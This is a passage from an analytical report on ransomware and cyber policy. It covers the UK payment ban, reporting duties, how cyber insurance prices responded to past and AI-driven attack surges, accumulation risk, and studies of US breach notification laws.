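On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransom payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils. Medium and large private organisations will have to report ransomware attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says that both measures will go into the National Security Bill, so neither is law yet. The government has not set a start date, size threshold or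 penalty, according to TrustList's *UK to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and infrastructure firms*.

The plan is narrower than the one the Home Office consulted on in January 2025. That version included a "payment prevention regime", under which victims outside the ban would have told officials before paying, and officials could have blocked payments that broke sanctions. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that neither the announcement nor the minister's statement mentioned this regime. Victims will instead have 72 hours to report an attack and will file a second report after 28 days. They will need to disclose a payment only after making it.

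The government argues that criminals will stop attacking organisations that can't pay. A ban on payments also gives victims a credible reason to refuse a demand. It solves a problem that no victim can solve alone, since each may be better off paying even though all would be safer if nobody did.

But a ban on ransom payments can deter criminals only if they know who it covers. The government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators, and a spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how a ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. A hospital is easy to recognise, but a criminal working through thousands of vulnerable servers may not check who owns them until after breaking in.

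A ban also hurts victims that have no other way to recover. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that the attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed a test result and contributed to a patient's death. Paying usually gets the victim a decryption key, but it doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Of 119 Dutch victims who paid, three never received a key, eight received one that was late or faulty, and nine faced a further demand. Meurs and colleagues oppose a general ban because it could ruin unprepared firms and push criminals towards selling stolen data. They prefer a tax on ransoms or a legal cap, which would let a victim truthfully say it can't pay more.

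Governments could instead forbid insurers to cover ransoms. The law firm Clyde & Co treats whether an insurer may cover a ransom as a separate legal question from whether a victim may pay one. Meurs and colleagues doubt that a ban on cover would achieve much, because an insurer's payment for lost business could still leave the victim with enough money to pay the ransom.

### Duties to report payments

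Since May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure to report any ransom payment within 72 hours.

Reporting duties don't stop victims from paying ransoms. The case for them is that governments know too little about ransomware to trace the money or judge whether their policies work. In the Dutch study, 34 of the 55 victims in the Netherlands that the response company helped had reported to the police voluntarily, so a duty that everyone obeyed would have added the other 21. Victims with the most to hide, such as those who paid a sanctioned group, are the least likely to obey.

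Under Australia's rule, only victims who pay must report, so a fall in reports could mean that fewer organisations were attacked or that more refused to pay. The British plan covers attacks as well as payments, which could let researchers distinguish the two. Researchers also can't easily compare Australian firms above the A$3 million threshold with smaller ones, since the smaller ones don't have to report.

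The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned organisations of possible attacks more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before (Martin, 2026, *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). More than half of the individual warnings drew on previously secret intelligence, so the increase isn't evidence that payment reports are helping.

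A British result will also be hard to interpret, because ransom income varies widely from year to year. Payments traced by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis fell from $766 million in 2021 to $457 million in 2022, then rose to $1.1 billion in 2023.

### What smaller ransoms do to the attacker's sums

In the break-even model described earlier, halving the value of a success deters a criminal as much as doubling the cost of an attempt. This makes it possible to compare the effects of insurance and AI.

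Suppose a fifth of victims have insurance, as in the Dutch data, and criminals can't tell in advance which ones. If insured victims pay as often as uninsured ones but 2.8 times as much, the average payout per victim is 36% higher than if nobody had insurance. This is equivalent to cutting the cost of an attempt from $3,000 to about $2,200, so uninsured firms face more attacks too. If only 14% of insured victims pay, compared with 24% of uninsured ones, the increase is 13%. Both estimates are probably too high because they assume that insurance causes the whole difference in ransoms. Even so, the effect is small compared with that of AI in the earlier example, which cut the cost from $3,000 to $300.

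A payment ban would also change little for criminals who can't tell which organisations it covers. Dutch healthcare, education and government victims together paid about 7% of the ransom money in the study. If they had paid nothing, the average payout would have fallen by 7%, equivalent to raising the cost of a $300 attempt to about $323.

A ban on ransom payments could do much more to protect an organisation that criminals recognise. If an attempt costs $300 and has a 2% chance of success, attacks lose money once a success is worth less than $15,000. A ban might push a hospital that would otherwise have been worth $50,000 below that threshold, provided the hospital obeyed it and the stolen records didn't sell for much. But the threshold falls with the attacker's costs. At $46 an attempt, the price of one long run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it would be $2,300 at the same success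 rate.

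## How the insurance market reacts when attacks surge

An insurer that charges a client more for neglecting its security may lose that client to a competitor, but the risk is smaller when every competitor is losing money too. Insurers can therefore demand the most from clients just after a run of heavy claims, and the least after several profitable years.

### The pricing cycle

The insurer in the earlier example collects $20 million a year in premiums and pays $9 million in claims, a loss ratio of 45%. Suppose commissions, staff and reinsurance cost another $7 million, leaving $4 million in profit. If attacks surge and claims rise by half, to $13.5 million, it loses $500,000. Insurers track this with the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a share of premiums. Here it rises from 80% to 102.5%, and anything above 100% means a loss.

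To get its loss ratio back to 45%, the insurer has to raise prices by 50%, but it can change a client's price only at renewal. If clients renew evenly through the year and the new prices start in January, the insurer earns $25 million in premiums that year instead of $30 million, and its loss ratio is still 54%. It earns the full $30 million the following year. The insurer also has to wait for renewal to add new security requirements, so they spread at the same pace.

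Some insurers and reinsurers respond to losses by selling less cover or leaving the market. The rest can then charge more and turn away applicants with weak security, a phase known as a hard market. Once profits return, new competitors enter and win clients with lower prices and easier terms, and the market softens again.

Insurers therefore put pressure on clients in response to past losses rather than the current danger. Discussing AI in Insurance Times, Tracey-Lee Kus, who runs the broker Aon's Global Broking Centre, argued that insurers who reprice once a year no longer have time to watch a new threat develop before they respond.

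### The ransomware surge of 2020 to 2022

Ransomware attacks climbed in 2020 as the pandemic sent office workers home and many firms opened remote access with weak protections. The resulting losses were the highest the cyber market had seen, according to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, the loss ratio rose from about 45% in 2019 to about two-thirds in 2020 and stayed there in 2021, according to figures insurers file with state regulators.

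Marsh publishes an index that compares the price of cover at renewal with the price a year earlier. Its figures for US cyber insurance were:

| Quarter | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +35% | +110% |
| Second | +56% | +79% |
| Third | +96% | +48% |
| Fourth | +130% | +28% |

A firm that paid $20,000 for cyber insurance at the end of 2020, and whose premium rose at the average rate, would have paid $46,000 a year later and about $59,000 at the end of 2022. Prices began rising soon after losses did, but the steepest increases came in late 2021, about a year after the surge began.

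Insurers also turned down more applicants and set sub-limits on ransomware, which lower the maximum payout for that kind of loss. According to Currat and colleagues, insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, endpoint monitoring and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest.

Higher premiums made discounts more valuable. The 15% discount in the earlier example would be worth almost $9,000 on a $59,000 premium, up from $3,000, though still less than the $15,000 a year endpoint monitoring cost. Being refused cover was probably the bigger threat, because a rejected firm had few other insurers to turn to.

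It is less clear how quickly clients complied. Marsh McLennan's two studies of controls and claims suggest that multi-factor authentication went from setting some of the broker's clients apart to being common among them in about four years. Neither study followed uninsured firms, so they can't show how much of that change insurers caused.

Others were also pushing for multi-factor authentication. President Biden ordered US federal agencies in May 2021 to adopt it within six months, and Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage customer relationships, began requiring it in February 2022. Firms that had set up remote access in a hurry also had time to fix it.

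The American Academy of Actuaries puts the average US loss ratio between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024. Better security may have helped bring it down from 67%, but price increases alone could have done so. If claims had stayed the same, premiums would have had to rise by only about half to bring the ratio down to 45%, and prices on Marsh's index more than doubled.

The ransom payments that Chainalysis traced fell in 2022 but rose again in 2023. Firms did not remove their new controls in 2023, so part of the earlier fall probably had little to do with defences. But insurers' loss ratios stayed low when payments rebounded, which is the best sign in the market-wide figures that insured firms had become harder to hurt. High prices and retentions would also have kept the ratios down.

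Cyber insurance prices worldwide began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, according to Dyson (2026), who reports on insurance for S&P Global. The hard market had lasted about three years, with the steepest price increases coming after the first year.

### Prices after the Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about 50 organisations that would use it for defence. Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, took the news seriously. Carrier Management reported that Fitch expected flaws to outnumber patches for some time and thought that AI could "materially increase attack volume". But Fitch also said that insurers were competing for customers and prices were soft.

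Prices kept falling in much of the world. Marsh's head of UK cyber placement, Serena France-Hayhurst, told Dyson in the summer that British prices were down 7% on average, and 19% for companies with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion. Colleagues with British clients had described the competition as "a bit of a bloodbath". In September Moody's was still warning that premiums were falling while attackers did weeks of work in hours (Recamara 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*).

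Cyber prices fell 4% worldwide in July to September 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, but were flat in the United States, according to Marsh's latest quarterly figures (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). S&P also sees a US plateau, with increases possible in the second half of 2027 and European prices still under pressure (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*).

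If US prices began rising in July 2027, 15 months after the Mythos announcement, the last clients would not renew at the new prices until mid-2028. By Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, open-weight models would have caught up with the leading models of April 2026 long before then.

Insurers could still scrutinise applicants more closely without raising prices. Two executives of the broker Willis Towers Watson wrote in Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026) that they had seen no change in prices or policy structure caused by Mythos. They expected closer scrutiny at renewal of how fast clients patch, whether they test their backups and whether they still run unsupported software. Tom Draper, who runs the British arm of Coalition, told Dyson that insurers should scan applicants with tools as advanced as the attackers'. Better scans could reach a whole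 market faster than price increases. But these are the expectations of people who sell cyber insurance. A better measure would be whether insurers refused more applicants for slow patching in 2026 than in 2025.

### Why prices fell while the threat grew

The profitable years after 2022 had attracted money and new firms, including managing general agents, which sell and underwrite policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk. Reinsurance was plentiful. Insurers had passed about 44% of their 2024 cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to an S&P survey described in *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets* (Jain, 2025). When reinsurers offer generous terms, an insurer can cut its prices and still limit its losses.

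Demand was not growing fast enough to use all this capacity. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, estimates that the market grew by 31% a year from 2017 to 2022 and only 5% a year after that. AM Best found that large companies with mature security were moving some or all of their cyber risk to captives, which are insurers that they own (Mixides, 2026, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*). Insurers that wanted to grow had to win clients from each other or find first-time buyers, whom France-Hayhurst described as particularly attractive.

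Severe attacks affect prices only if insurers pay for them. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for more than a month and left many small suppliers unable to sell to it. Dyson reports that this and other prominent attacks did not push prices up, partly because some victims had little or no cover. If most trailing-edge organisations are uninsured, a wave of attacks on them could do great damage without making insurers stricter.

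Even so, US claims were getting worse by 2025. The loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, according to the state regulators' annual report (summarised in Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). The number of claims rose by 20%, but the number of policies rose by 33%, mostly because insurers added small amounts of cyber cover to other business policies. These add-ons produce few large losses, so the number of claims is a poor measure of the danger to any one firm. The cost of claims is more informative. Premiums of US-based insurers grew by about 5%, so the higher loss ratio means that this cost grew by roughly 15%.

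The regulators called this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", since prices had then risen along with losses.

Insurers reply that losses are still manageable. France-Hayhurst said prices remained above their pre-2019 level and claims in Britain were relatively benign. David Warr, who manages cyber insurance for QBE in Britain, was seeing more claims but was comfortable with prices, and expected the market to respond if the trend continued. The figures partly support them. With expenses at 35% of premiums, as in the example above, a loss ratio of 53% gives a combined ratio of 88%, a healthy profit.

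S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* credits this profitability to insurers dropping or repricing poor business, insisting on strong controls and helping clients respond to attacks. If that is right, a firm can pay less for its policy and still have to use multi-factor authentication, so lower prices don't prove that insurers have relaxed their security requirements. Other terms have clearly loosened. Marsh found that buyers of all kinds of commercial insurance could generally get higher limits and lower retentions in the third quarter of 2026, and an executive at the insurer Markel told Dyson that cyber cover was "broader than ever".

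Some insurers also did worse than the average. QBE's US cyber business had a loss ratio of 74% in 2025 and Berkshire Hathaway's was 88%, while Beazley's was 16%. Insurers have also yet to bear some of the cost of recent attacks. AM Best found that claims by third parties, such as customers suing over stolen data, were trending up 30%, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Such claims take longer to settle, so an insurer can believe for a year or two that its prices are adequate when they aren't.

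S&P thinks insurers will most likely raise prices gradually and stay profitable. In the alternative it describes, insurers charge too little for a sustained period, lose money for several years, and then correct as they did in 2021, with sharp price rises and stricter underwriting. The second path would put more pressure on clients to improve their security, but only after attacks on enough of them had caused the losses.

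### When one flaw produces many claims

Insurers can absorb a steady rise in separate attacks by raising prices. They worry more about accumulation risk, the danger that one event will lead to many claims.

The insurer with 1,000 policies expects 30 claims a year. If attacks on its clients are independent, it will usually have between 25 and 35. With 100,000 policies it would expect 3,000, and the total would usually be within 2% of that, which is why insurers like to be large. But if 40% of clients run the same program, and attackers with a new exploit break into a tenth of those clients before a patch arrives, the smaller insurer receives 40 extra claims and the larger one 4,000. Both totals more than double, so being larger doesn't protect an insurer from this kind of surge. At $300,000 a claim, the smaller insurer would pay $21 million against premiums of $20 million, before expenses.

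AI makes such an event more plausible because it makes exploits for widely used programs cheaper. Flaws in cloud services add to the risk, since three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure and each had a significant outage in 2025. In Snape's *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, Alessandro Lezzi, Beazley's head of cyber risk, said that models like Mythos were expensive to run, which limited criminals' use of them, but that this could change. His point has since become less reassuring, because the open-weight model GLM-5.3 cheaply turned Firefox fixes into exploits.

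Henderson and colleagues tried to estimate how bad a mass event could be. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that had hit at least two victims, accounting for over 5,000 claims. Four of these were known catastrophes, including the CrowdStrike outage. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic damage and found that an event ten times larger was five to seven times rarer. If the pattern holds for events larger than any yet seen, one ten times the size of the largest in those years would occur every 30 to 40 years, and one a hundred times the size would occur about every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

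Insurers would pay only part of that, since most losses are uninsured. If they covered a tenth of the losses from the largest event, they would pay $10 billion to $25 billion, compared with about $16 billion in cyber premiums worldwide in 2025. Henderson and colleagues consider such losses catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance.

The estimate assumes that large events will keep occurring at their 2020 to 2024 rate, from before models like Mythos existed. If AI made mass attacks five times as frequent, the 206-year event would become a 41-year event. AI could also reduce the rate, because software makers are using it to remove flaws from shared programs. The number of victims is also only a rough guide to damage, since an hour-long outage at a thousand firms may cost less than a month-long one at ten.

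Reinsurers would carry much of the loss from a mass event. Beazley has bought more than $1 billion of protection against one. Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. But only one new cyber bond had appeared in 2026 by mid-July, a $35 million issue by Hannover Re that covers major cloud outages. S&P attributes the lack of new bonds to cheap conventional reinsurance.

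That dependence on reinsurers could end the soft market quickly. If one large event led them to withdraw, insurers everywhere would have less cover to sell at the same time, and prices would rise for careful firms as well as careless ones. CRC Group's *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* lists a large cloud outage, a supply-chain attack and widespread fraud using AI among the events that could bring back a hard market.

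### Exclusions instead of security demands

An insurer that fears a mass event can also lower its policies' limits or add exclusions. These changes protect the insurer immediately, even if its clients' defences stay the same. But they can make cover less useful, so firms have less reason to meet the security requirements for buying it.

The best-established exclusion in cyber policies is for war. In 2024 Lloyd's of London issued guidance on also excluding state-backed attacks outside a war, because such attacks can spread widely. Currat and colleagues note that courts may not yet have tested the wording. It is often hard to establish who was behind an attack, so a client may not know whether it is covered until long after the damage. Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as electricity grids and undersea cables. Clients can do little about either risk, so these exclusions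 do little to help them choose which controls to buy.

Exclusions for unpatched systems are different because the client can avoid them by patching. The Willis Towers Watson executives describe clauses that limit or deny payment when an attacker used a known flaw the client had not fixed, or when the client took unreasonably long to install a patch. Suppose a firm has a 3% yearly chance of a $300,000 insured loss, and 31% of such losses begin with an exploited flaw, the share Verizon found for breaches. Losing cover for those losses would cost the firm about $2,800 a year on average, nearly as much as a 15% discount on a $20,000 premium would save. The actual incentive is smaller because some attackers use flaws before a patch exists. The incentive also works only if the firm has read the clause and has someone to install the patches.

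Clauses that make clients pay a share of any ransomware loss apply more broadly. If a firm has a $50,000 retention and must pay 20% of the rest of a $400,000 loss, it pays an extra $70,000, whichever control failed. This makes every control that prevents ransomware more valuable to the firm, including ones the insurer can't see.

Some brokers expected insurers to go further and exclude attacks that use AI. George Grimshaw of the broker Clear Group said in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) that insurers were discussing this privately, and that Lloyd's might eventually require such an exclusion across its market, as it had for war. But Simon Hughes of the insurer Cowbell told Snape that insurers should not simply exclude the biggest threats, and Beazley preferred to spell out how its policies treat AI. By June 2026 Willis Towers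 Watson had found no clear evidence that insurers were seeking AI exclusions, and Currat and colleagues found that most cyber policies did not have them.

An exclusion for attacks that use AI would be hard to apply and remove much cover. The European Union's cybersecurity agency estimated that more than 80% of phishing emails between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. A firm cannot choose which tools its attackers use, so it could not restore its cover by improving its security.

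For most of 2026, competition pushed insurers to broaden their cover. Several developed policies for small suppliers that lose income when a large customer is attacked, as Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers did, and some extended their policies to outages at a client's own suppliers. S&P warns that these extensions add to accumulation risk, because one failed supplier can produce claims from every client that depends on it.

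## What breach notification laws changed

A breach notification law binds firms whether or not they buy insurance, and it doesn't vary with the insurance market as pressure from insurers does. How much it improves firms' security depends on what people do once they learn of a breach.

Breach notices could help in four ways. Customers could take their business elsewhere, investors or courts could punish the firm, and regulators could investigate it. The people whose data leaked could also protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit files so that nobody can borrow in their names. The first three cost the firm money, so a firm that fears them has a reason to secure its data beforehand. Credit freezes don't add to that incentive because they cost the firm nothing.

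### Customers mostly stay

In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card details from Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States. They had used a supplier's stolen login to get in and put malware on the tills. The company later estimated that the thieves took 56 million card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether shoppers punished the company for the breach.

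The breach affected every Home Depot store at once, so there were no untouched stores to compare. Lowe's, the main rival, was also unsuitable because it would have gained any customers that Home Depot lost. Hydari and colleagues instead compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles, where angry shoppers could easily switch, with 114 that did not. They used debit card purchases at these stores, processed by one large bank, for the nine weeks before the news and the eleven weeks after it.

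The estimated difference in sales between the stores near a Lowe's and the others was zero, but the margin of error was about 18% either way, so the test could have missed a 10% fall. Visits, which were estimated more precisely, were about 1% higher at the stores near a Lowe's, with a margin of error of about 6%. Home Depot doesn't seem to have expected a boycott. In its statement of 18 September, it warned investors about legal and repair costs but not about lost customers.

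Other studies have found only a temporary reaction. Hydari and colleagues cite research on a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which criminals had breached. Customers of that channel spent less at first, though loyal customers cut back less than others, and some customers moved to the retailer's other channels. The effect wore off with time. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, cite a comparison in which breached firms' sales grew faster over the following year than those of unbreached firms.

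Customers have little to gain by leaving, because the thieves already have their data and a competitor may be no safer. Romanosky and colleagues mention that disclosure worked much better for restaurants. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, the grades improved and fewer people caught food-borne diseases. Diners can compare grades before they choose a restaurant, but a breach notice reaches customers after the damage, and they learn nothing from it about the firm's competitors.

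### Investors and courts

Share prices fall slightly and briefly when firms disclose breaches. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found an average fall of 0.6% on the day of disclosure. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $6 million, which shareholders soon recover. Kesari cites later work that also found only short-term dips, and evidence that people with inside knowledge trade on breaches before the public hears of them. Someone who profits from breaches this way has less reason to prevent them.

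A small fall in the share price can still influence managers. When the US government made industrial firms report their toxic emissions, share prices fell by about 0.3% on average after the first reports, and the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions the most. But every firm above the pollution threshold had to report, while most firms do not expect a breach in any given year. A firm with a 3% chance of a breach would expect to lose less than 0.02% of its value a year, even if the fall in its share price after a breach were permanent.

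Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, make the best case that investors matter. After states passed notification laws, firms' cost of equity fell on average. This is the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, and it rises with risk. It fell less for firms that were already managing their cyber risk. Firms also became more likely to increase security investment and to have a cybersecurity officer. Ashraf and Sunder conclude that the laws led managers to reduce risk. The smaller effect on careful firms supports this conclusion, since those firms had less left to fix.

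Other researchers disagree about the direction of the change, and Mihet et al. (2024) cite three studies in which the laws increased firms' breach-related risk. Both results are possible because a law can make breaches both rarer and more expensive. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million, an expected loss of $40,000. If a law reduces the chance to 3% but raises the cost to $1.5 million, the expected loss rises to $45,000, even though the firm is harder to break into. If the cost rises only to $1.2 million, the expected loss falls to $36,000. Investors' view of a firm's risk is therefore a poor guide to how good its defences are. It is also available only for companies with traded shares, which excludes most trailing-edge organisations.

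Lawsuits transfer only part of the harm back to the firm. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compares victims' losses from two large breaches with the firms' settlements. Identity theft rose significantly one to two months after very large breaches. Multiplying that rise by victims' out-of-pocket costs gives a cautious estimate of the harm, which was 5 times the settlements for the 2009 breach at the payment company Heartland and 16 times for the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. The firms also had legal and repair costs, but those did not compensate victims.

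One obstacle for victims is showing that they have been harmed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists nine federal decisions on whether victims may sue. Judges allowed it in eight, sometimes only because the theft had raised the victims' risk of fraud. In the ninth, from 2012, the judges required actual harm. Even when allowed to sue, someone whose details have leaked from several firms may be unable to prove which leak the thief used. Kesari cites research in which firms settled 30% more often when victims claimed a financial loss.

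California has since tried to solve this problem by setting damages of at least $100 per record. A firm that lost 100,000 records could owe $10 million even if nobody could prove a loss. Kesari left California out of the analysis of rights to sue because its provision was too recent, so existing estimates don't cover the strongest threat of lawsuits.

### What happened to identity theft

Like Kesari, Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the FTC. Their data covered every state from 2002 to 2009, in half-year periods. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach notification law. They used the two-way fixed effects regression described earlier. An early version of the paper found no statistically significant effect. A later draft estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, and the published estimate is 6.1%.

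*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) extended the period to 2017 and used a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and uses the data to narrow it. Kesari's study and Vaaler and Greenwood's study covered longer periods with the methods described earlier.

| Study | Years | Method | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | Regression on states and half-years | −6.1% |
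| Bisogni and Asghari | 2005–2017 | Bayesian model | Slight fall |
| Kesari | 2000–2020 | Staggered synthetic control | −5.6% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2010 | Difference-in-differences | About −5% |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | 2005–2019 | Difference-in-differences | About −3%, not significant |

These studies' results are closer to each other than their conclusions suggest. Vaaler and Greenwood conclude that the early fall did not last, but the margin of error on their long-run estimate runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 2%, which includes Kesari's estimate. A fall of a few per cent fits all five rows. However, all the studies rely on FTC complaints, so any fault in those complaints would affect every row.

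Complaints may be an unreliable measure of identity theft. Bisogni and Asghari cite a survey that put the number of American victims in 2017 at 16.7 million. In their data, the highest number of complaints in any year was 440,068, less than 3% of that figure. A small change in victims' willingness to complain could therefore hide the effect of a law or be mistaken for one.

The effect may also appear to fade when it hasn't. If the first few laws raised national companies' standards everywhere, a law in a late-adopting state would have had little left to change. Kesari estimates that reports rose in Texas and Florida after those states passed their laws. The later comparisons measure what one more state law added to those already in force, rather than the laws' combined effect.

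Even if the fall is real, it does not show that firms became more secure, because people told of a breach may have protected themselves. Surveys cited by Romanosky and colleagues trace between 12% and 35% of identity theft to data held by firms, though many victims never learn how the thief got their details. Kesari cites figures suggesting that between 9% and 30% of people accept identity protection when a breached firm offers it. If a quarter of identity theft comes from firms' data and a fifth of the people affected protect themselves completely, identity theft would fall by 5%, close to the measured effect, without any firm changing its security. With the lowest figures the fall would be about 1%, and with the highest about 10%.

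### Who has to be told

Since all state laws require notice to the people affected, Kesari looked at what happened when states added other provisions.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notice required if a thief takes encrypted data together with the key | −11.5% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for telling people | −9.3% |
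| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required even when the firm thinks the risk is low | +4.9% |

The five reductions can't all be separate effects, because they add up to 41% and none of those surveys traces that large a share of identity theft to firms' data. If a state adopted a deadline and a requirement to notify its attorney general in the same amendment, Kesari's method would attribute the same fall to both provisions.

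The encryption result is particularly hard to believe. Most laws excuse a firm from notifying people if the stolen data were encrypted, but some states have removed this exemption for cases where the thief also has the key. If a quarter of identity theft cases come from firms' data, that change would have had to prevent nearly half of those cases. Kesari notes that Californian legislators hoped to push firms into encrypting their data, which might explain part of the effect. But states that tighten the exemption may well be taking other measures against identity theft at the same time.

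The deadline result is also weak. Before the deadlines took effect, Kesari's synthetic states matched the real ones much less closely than they did for any other provision. Most deadlines are 45, 60 or 90 days, but identity theft begins to rise within a month or two of a large breach, so some people will be notified only after a thief has used their details.

Requiring more notices did not always reduce identity theft. In states where firms had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk, reports of identity theft rose by about 5%. Notices don't seem to prompt many extra complaints, so the rise may have happened because people who receive a lot of notices stop reading them, a danger that Romanosky and colleagues mention. Kesari prefers an explanation based on firms' behaviour. In states with a low-risk exemption, a firm usually has to investigate a breach to use it, and the systems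 it needs for that may also improve its security.

An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, used a different statistical method and data up to 2015. Its findings on deadlines, encryption and low-risk breaches are the opposite of Kesari's. Both studies find that identity theft falls when firms must also notify regulators and credit agencies, and when victims can sue. This agreement is not conclusive because the studies use similar data, but the results about who receives the notice at least held with a different method.

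These recipients may matter because most people do nothing when they get a letter. A credit agency can watch for suspicious applications on behalf of people who never opened theirs, and a regulator can warn the public. The attorneys general of six states publish the notices on their websites. Bisogni and Asghari found that publication helps security specialists learn about breaches they would otherwise miss.

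Regulators can also punish firms, which might lead other firms to improve their security. In 2018 a group of states reached a $148 million settlement with Uber over a data breach. But such cases are rare, because attorneys general concentrate on prominent breaches and have few staff. California's attorney general had 23 lawyers and a $5 million budget for consumer protection, according to a study that Kesari cites. Kesari's method can't separate the effect of firms' fear of investigation from the effect of the help that victims receive.

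The fear of punishment is also weaker if a firm can hide the breach. Vaaler and Greenwood cite a theoretical analysis by Laube and Böhme, who concluded that mandatory reporting is unlikely to reduce breaches much because regulators struggle to set the right level of audits and penalties. When Romanosky and colleagues wrote their draft, Arizona and Arkansas capped the civil penalty for failing to notify at $10,000. Under that cap, a firm that expected disclosure to cost $300,000 would save money by keeping quiet even if it were certain to be caught, unless victims also sued.

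### What firms changed

Identity theft is an indirect measure of security, so some researchers have looked at what firms did. Web servers send the name and version of their software along with each page, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved this information for many sites over the years. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, used these records to work out how old the server software of 213,810 companies was. Software age is a useful measure of security because firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach.

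After California passed its breach notification law in 2002, firms headquartered in the state ran software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, with the largest change among big firms. The average change was 0.33 months, or about ten days, which implies that the typical software was around a year and a half old. For the 1,000 most visited sites, the change was about a month.

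These figures probably understate the law's effect, because it also applied to firms elsewhere with Californian customers. But even if the true effect were three times as large, firms would have been running software about a month newer. That gives little protection from attackers who use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit within hours.

Firms may respond more when the law rewards a particular control. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with notification laws. Encryption usually saves a hospital the cost and embarrassment of disclosure, but it doesn't keep intruders out or stop ransomware from disrupting care.

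### Why two studies of breaches disagree

Two difference-in-differences studies of whether the laws reduced breaches reached conflicting conclusions. Vaaler and Greenwood found no effect, while *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2024) found a significant fall.

Vaaler and Greenwood counted breaches by state and year from 2005 to 2019, using public reports collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. After a state passed a law, its count fell by about 4% relative to other states. The margin of error runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 21%, so a law that prevented a fifth of breaches could have produced the same result. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show that the true effect is close to zero, although they call this and their other results "precisely estimated nulls".

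They supported their claim with a test that treats any change smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as negligible. The number of records stolen varies so much between states and years that, by this test, a law that cut the number by 80% would have had no meaningful effect.

They also found no effect when they looked at hacking or employee errors, left out the largest companies, or considered only laws that required notice to the attorney general. State laws on how organisations must secure and dispose of data had no detectable effect either. Perhaps none of these laws work, but finding no effect from several kinds of law may also mean that the measure is too noisy to detect a moderate improvement.

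The timing of adoption may be part of the problem. In Vaaler and Greenwood's estimate for stolen records, 85% of the weight comes from comparing new adopters with states that already had a law, and such comparisons can hide an effect for the reason given earlier. In the other 15%, which compares new adopters with states that did not yet have a law, stolen records fell by almost 80%. That figure is too large and too uncertain to take literally, since one huge breach can dominate a state's total. Vaaler and Greenwood also tried a newer method that avoids comparisons with earlier adopters, and still saw no clear fall in stolen records. They had no version of either check suited to the number of breaches, which is the more informative measure.

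The Clearinghouse often assigns a breach to the state where the firm is based, but the law that applies depends on where the victims live. Equifax, for example, had to notify people in every state with a notification law, whatever its home state required. Many firms based in states without a law were therefore already subject to other states' laws, so the measured effect of adopting a law is smaller than the true effect.

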